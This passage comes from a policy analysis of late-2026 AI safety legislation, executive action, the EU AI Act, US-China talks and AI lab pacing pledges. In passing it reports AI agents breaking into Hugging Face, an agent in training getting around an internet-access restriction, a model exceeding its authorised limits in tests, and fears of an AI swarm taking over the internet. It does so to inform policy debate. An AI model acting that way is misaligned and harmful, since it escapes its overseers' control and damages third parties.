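Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, has come closest to proposing what the most ambitious advocates want. On 23 September 2026, he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The L.A. Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to release an advanced system.

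Companies would also need a federal charter, and executives who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders said he modelled the penalties on laws against unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Casar said the bill would prohibit "AI building AI", in which AI systems help build more capable ones, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

The nuclear freeze would have bound both superpowers, but this bill would be an American statute and couldn't stop AI work in China. Republicans already cite competition with China against much milder bills. Advocates can answer that the most capable systems are American, but that argument weakens if Chinese developers catch up during a pause.

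Sanders is unlikely to lose anything by sponsoring the bill, because his term runs until January 2031 and his supporters already distrust large technology companies. His sponsorship is therefore weaker evidence of commitment than Hawley's break with his party. But his commitment probably matters less than the bill's lack of votes, since even narrower bills have stalled in Congress.

The idea has other supporters who could outlast him. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, co-sponsored the bill, and *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists two newly elected Michigan Democrats with similar aims. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat, wants to ban both superintelligence and AI systems that design better ones. William Lawrence, who won a House seat while campaigning against data centres, called for a pause in AI development.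 Their positions may make compulsory audits look moderate, but they could also lead Republicans to associate AI safety with the left wing of the Democratic Party.

### The House and the price of a deal

The most detailed bipartisan AI bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte chairs his party's policy committee in the House. He is a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI, so his interest in the subject predates the recent alarm about it.

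The bill grew out of a 269-page draft that the two released in June 2026. The draft defined a risk as catastrophic if an AI system could foreseeably help kill or badly injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. It listed three routes to such harm: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and harmful actions taken without meaningful human oversight. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire outside auditors every six months. The draft would also have given a federal AI testing centre $300 million over three years.

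The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, keeps the safety plans, outside reviews and incident reports. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would cover internal models like the one involved in the Hugging Face break-in, but the secretary, a presidential appointee, would have to be willing to use it.

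In return, Obernolte wanted Washington to override state laws. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models, unless Congress extended the ban. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. A draft under negotiation in the Senate offered a similar exchange. It would have overridden state laws while imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

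After the election, Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November she proposed that federal law should override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). She also wants to require audits when companies use AI systems to build better ones. Obernolte had not agreed to these changes by the end of the month, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

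That would make the bill better for AI safety advocates but harder to pass. Trahan can get it through the House with Democratic votes, but without Obernolte she'll find it harder to win Republican senators or Trump's signature. Advocates need to decide how much state power they would trade for a federal law. At the very least, they should reject any bill that would override state laws for longer than its new federal duties would last.

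Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. In November Moran helped found an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. A caucus can help draft bills and recruit support, but joining one doesn't commit a member to vote for anything.

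| Bill | Sponsors | Main effect | Status by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Compulsory federal testing | Sent to Senate Commerce Committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Safety plans, outside reviews, emergency powers | Sent to House Energy and Commerce Committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Ability to shut systems down | Introduced; Lieu plans to push it in the new Congress |
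| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban, and a pause until there are federal rules | Introduced in both houses |

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State legislators have achieved more. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, took up frontier AI before there was much to gain from it. His bill SB 1047, which passed the California legislature in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to assess them for catastrophic risks, be able to shut them down and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued companies that broke the rules.

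Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and formed a group of experts to recommend an alternative. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *California State Senator Eyes Pelosi's House Seat* (2025), the law requires developers of powerful systems to disclose how they manage safety risks, creates a process for reporting catastrophic incidents and protects employees who raise concerns. It also set up a public computing service for researchers.

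In SB 53, Wiener dropped the outside audits and the shutdown requirement, giving up most of the control he had asked for but keeping most of the disclosure. Companies have to obey SB 53, whereas the weakened text that the freeze sponsors in Congress accepted restrained nobody. Wiener probably did not change his mind about what he gave up. In Entrevue's *A New Face in US Congress to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, an account of an interview he gave just after his election to Congress, he calls for a federal regulator, compulsory testing and audits, and an emergency stop mechanism, a list that includes much of what he lost in 2024.

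Wiener won the House seat that Nancy Pelosi is giving up, although she had endorsed his opponent, Connie Chan. He is also well known for his work on housing and transgender rights, so his victory is weak evidence of how San Francisco votes on AI safety. He'll be a new member of a 435-seat House, with far less influence than he had in California. He told his interviewer that he was only "cautiously optimistic" that Congress would act.

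### New York, Illinois and Colorado

Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed required large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents to the attorney general. They also had to ensure that their models didn't create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of losses above $1 billion, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. This last duty was the strongest because it limited what companies could release, while the others only required disclosure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, which relies mainly on disclosure.

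Illinois's law covers audits, which Wiener had failed to get into SB 53. The state laws suggest that a demand that fails in one legislature can succeed in another. The nuclear freeze movement never had this advantage, because no state could stop missile production.

State laws can also be weakened after they pass. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law, which Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department had challenged in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Manny Rutinel, one of the architects of the 2024 law, won a seat in Congress six months after it was replaced.

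### Members of Parliament

In Britain, advocates have recruited many legislators, but no law has resulted. ControlAI, a campaign group, asks members of both houses of Parliament to support binding rules for the most powerful AI systems, and by December 2025 more than a hundred had done so. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also called for an AI bill. Legislators risk very little by signing a statement of support, and the government can reject a committee's recommendations.

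The most useful recruits are probably members of the governing Labour Party. In its 2024 manifesto, written in opposition, Labour promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models, but it has not passed them in government. This pattern is what one would expect from Farah's research on left-wing parties. A government with a large majority could pass such a law quickly, so persuading a few ministers would help more than another hundred signatures.

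### Money for and against

Legislators who sponsor AI safety bills now face well-funded opponents. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, wants light federal rules in place of state ones. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that two former members of Congress founded a rival network, Public First, to support candidates who favour regulation. Half of the $80 million that Public First's main group had raised came from the AI company Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

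NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and that 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 won, with two races still undecided. The two win rates aren't comparable because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, so the individual races are more informative.

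| Candidate | Spending by AI-funded committees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, New York | $8 million against him (Leading the Future); $15 million for him (Public First) | Lost Democratic primary |
| Scott Wiener, California | More than $3 million for him (Public First) | Won seat |
| Valerie Foushee, North Carolina | More than $1.6 million for her (Public First) | Won Democratic primary and seat |
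| Jared Moskowitz, Florida | More than $300,000 for him (Leading the Future) | Won seat |
| Darline Graham, South Carolina | $4.8 million for her (Leading the Future and a linked committee) | Lost Senate race |

The figures for Foushee, Moskowitz and Graham come from *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler. Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, so her victory kept a potential ally in an influential position.

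Bores's defeat is the clearest warning to other sponsors. He had told voters about his work on AI, and he was Leading the Future's first major target. But his defeat is difficult to interpret, because Public First spent nearly twice as much to help him as Leading the Future spent to stop him. The attacks may have worked anyway, or he may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI. Even so, a state legislator deciding whether to sponsor a similar bill would notice that doing so could attract $8 million of hostile advertising.

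The defeat also hurt the people who had funded it. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman cancelled a planned donation of $25 million. By election day, two-thirds of voters said in an exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, of the progressive group Groundwork Collective, thinks members of Congress will now fear those voters more than the industry's money. He may be right, but the Democrats won so widely in November that it's unclear how many candidates who favoured regulation won because of that position. Many voters were also angry about data centres, and a member of Congress can satisfy them without doing anything about dangerous models.

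Campaign spending didn't reliably win candidates' agreement, either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governorship, and he then supported state AI regulations. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. But Leading the Future needs less from its candidates than Public First does, because it takes 60 senators to advance most bills and only 41 to block them.

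Public First's support creates its own problem, because so much of the money comes from Anthropic, which builds frontier models. Wiener's opponents used it to portray him as too close to the technology industry. He called the attacks "shockingly cynical" and said the group supported him because he had been the first elected official in the country to introduce AI regulation. He wrote SB 1047 before Public First existed, which supports his account. But AI safety advocates who want a pause would need him to vote for a bill that could halt Anthropic's own work, and his record doesn't show whether he would.

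## Which government officials could be allies, and what can they deliver?

Presidents and regulators can act on AI without waiting for sixty senators. As of December 2026, Donald Trump has the most power to help AI safety advocates and shows little sign of wanting to. The European Commission has the strongest legal powers over frontier models, but it has held them for only four months. Some of the officials who know most about the risks work at government testing institutes, which can't stop a company from releasing a model.

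### What Trump has said, and when

In September, several heads of AI companies called for slower development. Trump replied that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026)). He made his remark about a hoax the same month, in a phone call to Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference (Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*). Before receiving the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Washington on 24 September, Trump said he wanted to leave "Super Intelligence", his name for AI, "exactly where it is" (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)).

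Trump's tone changed after the midterms. In a television interview on 8 November, five days after his party lost both houses of Congress, he said "I don't mind guardrails" and seemed open to working on them with Democrats. But he wanted none that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). When the interviewer, Ross Douthat, asked whether he thought the risk wasn't real, Trump said it was "not nearly as real" as people claim (Freedom Bunker, *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes*, 2026). On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

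Trump seems to have responded more to pressure than to persuasion, because the change followed an election and he has lost nothing by it so far. Pressure can still produce results, as it did with Reagan's staff. But Trump can't run for president again, so voters can pressure him only through his party.

Trump also told Douthat that China "has no guardrails", which is wrong. Since 2023 China has required companies to assess the security of generative AI services and register them before offering them to the public, though these rules largely aim to control content.

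### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also ensures that they don't break into computer systems in unintended ways.
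2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks them from outside.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

As written, the accord goes further than California's SB 53, whose requirement for outside audits was removed before it passed. The accord also applies while a company is still training a model, which matters because the Hugging Face break-in mainly involved an internal model.

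But the government can't enforce any of it. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory duties. It doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, and none of its four layers requires a company to stop training a model that fails. The auditors report to the board, so the public may never see their findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" (Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*).

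State law could make some of these promises enforceable. SB 53 lets California fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published safety framework. A company that copied its promises under the accord into that framework could be fined for ignoring them. But the company would have to choose to do this, and the law would have to survive federal attempts to override it.

The accord says that its measures could eventually become law. That is probably its main value to AI safety advocates, because a legislator who proposes compulsory audits can now cite six companies' written acceptance of outside audits. Otherwise, the accord helps Trump as the Jackson-Warner resolution helped Reagan, because it lets Trump endorse oversight without restricting any company.

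### Clayton, the prosecutors and the trade commission

On 4 October 2026 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and senior officials from the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. They have 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what role the government should play. They will also review how agencies learn about AI-related hacks and other failures, and suggest better ways to respond, including by using the government's existing powers, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

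Clayton is not an AI specialist. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes him as a corporate lawyer who led the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) during Trump's first term and has worked as a federal prosecutor in New York. The best reason to think he might restrain AI companies is that he has used existing law against a new industry before. At the SEC he created a cyber unit, and the agency brought 57 cases over digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies, according to Népszava's *Trump megnevezte a Fehér Ház AI-főnökét*. He also chaired the board of Apollo, an investment firm that has put billions of dollars into AI and other digital infrastructure.

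Clayton will probably oppose a pause, whatever his private views. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. He also told CNBC that he didn't think any American should consider halting development a good strategy. He was taking on a job for Trump when he said this, so it is weak evidence of what he believes. Advocates who want companies to report accidents have a better chance with him, because reporting is already part of his assignment. Trump has told the Force to consult public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies, which gives advocates a way to reach it before February.

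The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memo of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. The task force will mainly coordinate cases against people who misuse AI. It will also advise on proposals that promote the technology "without burdensome regulation", according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Stephen Weiss, a co-chair, says the department will press companies to maintain internal safeguards over how their systems behave (ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*). But the task force has also absorbed a group that the department formed in January to challenge state AI laws in court, so it may end up asking companies to be careful while challenging the laws that require them to be.

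Trump described the department's role more dramatically in his November interview. He said it had told someone who was reportedly doing "something bad with AI" to get ready to go to jail. He agreed with Douthat that this was the head of a big AI company, and that the person had "totally changed everything" afterwards. He wouldn't give a name, so the story is impossible to check. If it's true, a president can change a company's conduct with a phone call, without a new law. But the call would set no rule for other companies, and a president could just as easily threaten a company for criticising him.

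The FTC is a more orderly way to use executive power. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It can demand documents and sue companies that deceive consumers, so it could act against a company that made false claims about its safety measures. It can't license models, and it has no general power to stop a company from building a dangerous one. Little about the investigation is public, and Ferguson's place in the Super Intelligence Force means he also reports to a president who wants few restrictions.

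### Officials who test models

Career officials and technical staff rarely make the final decision about a model, but they can tell decision-makers what it can do. The main American body for this work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that succeeded the safety institute set up under President Joe Biden. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is larger. Both test frontier models, often before release, under voluntary agreements with the companies, but neither has the legal power to block a release.

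In September 2025, OpenAI said the American centre had used this access to find two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with another technique could take control of that computer about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse.

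This made the product safer without a new law. But OpenAI had good reason to want those flaws found and fixed. A company has much less reason to cooperate if the tests suggest it should not release a model at all. It could ignore the result or stop giving the institute early access.

The institutes may have more influence through their advice. The Soviet physicists who advised Gorbachev had no authority over missiles either. In 2025 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, appointed Jade Leung, the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer, as his AI adviser, which gave the institute direct access to him. Her advice is mostly private, and Labour has not passed the binding rules it promised, so there's little evidence that this access changed policy.

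In Washington, it is less clear how the testers' findings would reach the president. None of the four leaders of Clayton's Force comes from the Commerce Department, where the testing centre is. The centre's staff could still influence the February report if Clayton asks them to help write it, and it would be worth finding out whether that will happen.

AI safety advocates should not expect these officials to campaign for them, because an institute that called for a pause would probably lose the companies' cooperation and the government's trust. It can help advocates more by producing evidence that ministers and companies cannot easily dismiss.

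### The Commission's power to forbid

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can order a company to withdraw a model. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk", who must assess and reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

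The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model or remove it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also gives a panel of independent scientists the legal right to formally alert the Commission to a dangerous model, whereas Gorbachev's scientific advisers had access only because he was willing to listen to them.

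These powers mainly cover models that companies offer in Europe. They might not cover a system that an American laboratory uses only internally, and a company could avoid an order by selling its model only outside Europe. Companies also have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply with the Act.

It's too early to tell how willing the Commission is to use its powers. In November 2025 it proposed postponing other parts of the Act to reduce the burden on companies. Trump has also threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thinks discriminate against American firms. An order against a leading American model would risk such tariffs, so it would be good evidence of the Commission's commitment. But the powers belong to the institution, so they will still exist when the present commissioners leave.

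### The dialogue with China

Even a president who wanted to slow AI down would face the objection that China would continue. This is why the US-China dialogue matters to advocates of a verified international pause, although neither government has proposed such a pause.

American and Chinese officials had held talks on AI by 21 September (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).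 But on 29 September Trump said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing the technology, according to Cybernews.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has been more encouraging. In a November speech he said the United States and China were establishing a direct channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. He also expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This would be far short of an agreement to limit anything, but governments that want to verify limits later will need testing methods that both sides trust, and specialists could start working on them now.

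It isn't clear whether the promised session took place. Before leaving for China, Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). The presidents discussed AI there on 19 November, but a summit conversation is a poor substitute for a meeting of specialists, and neither government appears to have announced a formal session by late November.

After the summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi had called on the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip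 row* reported that the Chinese government's account also promised more cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough and the United States had not yet published its own account.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi had already agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version of the new understanding is broader, but it limits only how armed forces use AI, not how powerful the AI that companies build can be. Relations over the technology were also getting worse. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, which China opposed (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade,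 tech disputes linger*).

### Is there a Reagan or a Gorbachev?

Trump could help get an AI treaty through the Senate, as Reagan did with the INF Treaty, because Republican senators would find it hard to criticize an agreement he had negotiated as weak.

Reagan's aides supplied evidence of what he wanted, but we have no similar evidence that Trump wants such an agreement. Almost all the evidence about Trump's views on AI is public, and most of it suggests that he doesn't. He has shown interest in negotiating over nuclear weapons. In 1984 he told the Washington Post that he would like to negotiate an arms agreement with the Soviet Union, and this November he said that he was discussing "denuclearisation" with other leaders. He may therefore accept that rivals can bargain over a dangerous technology, but he hasn't shown that he thinks of AI as one.

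Much of the evidence for Reagan's private views, however, became public only after he left office. Freeze campaigners in 1982 had good reason to consider Reagan at least as hostile as Trump seems now. Trump's private views could also differ from his public ones, but advocates can't base a strategy on that possibility.

Xi has the kind of power Gorbachev had. He could order Chinese laboratories to stop without a legislative vote, and Evangelista's research suggests that advisers who convinced such a leader could get results quickly. In Shenzhen he called for China and the United States to coordinate against AI's safety risks. But this is weak evidence of conviction, because a country that is behind has more to gain from an agreement that slows the one ahead, and Trump puts China a year behind the United States. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests while the Americans continued theirs, but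 Xi has announced no comparable pause in AI development. Foreigners also know very little about what Chinese scientists tell him in private. The American physicists who visited Moscow in 1983 were just as unsure of their hosts' influence.

Bessent may resemble George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, more than he resembles either leader. He describes the dialogue with China in more ambitious terms than Trump does, but he also supports restricting China's access to advanced chips. The evidence for his views is a few speeches and interviews. If he is serious about comparing testing methods, he could show it by sending specialists from the Commerce Department's testing centre to meet their Chinese counterparts.

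## Can the heads of AI laboratories be allies?

The head of an AI company can order it to slow its work without needing a treaty or sixty votes in the Senate. Since the summer of 2026, several of these executives have said that the industry should slow down, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each held back some training or a release. But these companies sell the systems that AI safety advocates want to limit, and a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others. Some of these executives have also made similar promises before and dropped them.

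### The weapons laboratories and the test ban

The closest nuclear precedent is discouraging. In the 1970s the United States designed all its nuclear weapons at two laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1978). In June 1978, while Jimmy Carter was negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, the laboratories' directors, Harold Agnew and Roger Batzel, met him to argue against it. They said that without tests the country would gradually lose confidence that its weapons worked. Agnew later claimed that they had changed Carter's mind.

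The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the ban too, and Kincade, in *Banning nuclear tests*, also blames vigorous lobbying and doubts about whether the Senate would approve a treaty. In July, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Paul Warnke, the head of the arms control agency, wrote to Carter in favour of the ban, according to the National Security Archive's *The Test Ban Challenge*. But by autumn American negotiators were offering a ban of only three years.

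Kincade noticed that the argument had shifted from whether anyone could detect Soviet cheating to whether American weapons would stay reliable. This helped the directors, because hardly anyone outside the laboratories could judge a claim about ageing warheads, while many outside seismologists could judge one about detecting explosions. Norris Bradbury, who had run Los Alamos for twenty-five years before Agnew, was an exception. In August 1978 he wrote to Carter with the physicist Richard Garwin and Carson Mark, who had led theoretical work at Los Alamos. They said the laboratories could keep the weapons reliable without nuclear tests. Events have mostly supported them, since the laboratories vouched for the stockpile for decades after tests stopped in 1992, though with far better computers than Agnew had.

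Agnew and Batzel stood to lose their laboratories' most important experiments and, eventually, the designers who knew how to run them, but they had no fortune at stake. The University of California ran both laboratories for the government, and neither had shareholders. The head of an AI company has investors, customers and usually a large personal stake, so we would expect AI companies to resist limits even harder than the weapons laboratories did. That makes it surprising that some of their heads ask for limits, and advocates shouldn't dismiss those requests.

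The comparison holds best for expertise, because few outsiders know enough to contradict a company that claims a model is safe enough to use or that a pause wouldn't work. It is weakest for control, because Carter could have stopped nuclear tests over the directors' objections. The head of an AI company can stop it from training a model, but no American official has a clear legal power to do so.

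### Amodei's three steps

The most detailed proposal for a slowdown came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), written on 12 September, he argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable, because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer and because OpenAI's agents had worked together to break into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

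Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government support, because the law makes it hard for competitors to coordinate.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

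Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. This was the only one it could take alone, but also the one that doesn't slow anything by itself. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to give evaluators similar access. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but then said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which mainly involved a model OpenAI had never released.

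Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis leads, supported the call, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed with it (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. Zuckerberg could commit Meta whenever he liked because he controls most of its votes, whereas Hassabis runs only one part of Google and can't commit the whole company.

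### What earlier promises were worth

These men probably didn't invent their fears to sell products. Altman wrote in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, five years before Anthropic's founding. Judged by their early records, as Reagan can be judged by his early papers, both appear sincere. But both went on to build the technology, so their beliefs are a poor guide to what they will do.

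In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable models and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. In May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for the country's lead in AI. He may have changed his mind about the dangers or about Chinese competition. But asking for licences also carried little risk for him in 2023, when Congress was not close to requiring them, and by 2025 he was addressing a Republican majority that wanted less regulation.

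Musk's record is even more mixed. He signed the March 2023 open letter asking for a pause and launched his own AI company the same year. In 2024 he supported California's SB 1047, which most of the industry opposed. His company later sued to block Colorado's AI law.

Anthropic made the most specific promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed it to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic would no longer stop on its own if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It withdrew the pledge at about the time when it might have had to pause. The company can fairly argue that a pause does little good if a less careful rival overtakes it, but that was equally true in 2023, when the pledge demanded little because the models were weaker.

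OpenAI had made no such pledge and paused more often. In August 2026, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*, it stopped some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. The next month an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access, and OpenAI paused other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by Thanksgiving.

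No law required these pauses, and the cancelled launch must have cost OpenAI money. But a company whose agents have just broken into another firm has good commercial and legal reasons to stop and check. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The pauses show that the head of a laboratory can stop its work within days, but they are weaker evidence that one will do so before something has gone wrong.

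### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has largely kept its September pledge with one organisation, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and investigates their risks. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing what they cover. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators published, so these terms seem better than the ones METR started with.

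Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs the company's approval to publish. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic is directly funding the work of Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The day they announced this, more than 100 researchers published a letter arguing that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they examine. Anthropic agrees that governments or a common pool should eventually pay for evaluations.

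An investigation that METR began before the pledge shows how much redactions can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that publishing the causes of the company's acceleration would show others how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). That is a reasonable argument, and Anthropic has an obvious commercial reason to make it. Whatever the motive, outsiders can't see the redacted evidence and have to trust METR. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, doesn't, because METR has ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it takes no money from AI companies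 or their executives.

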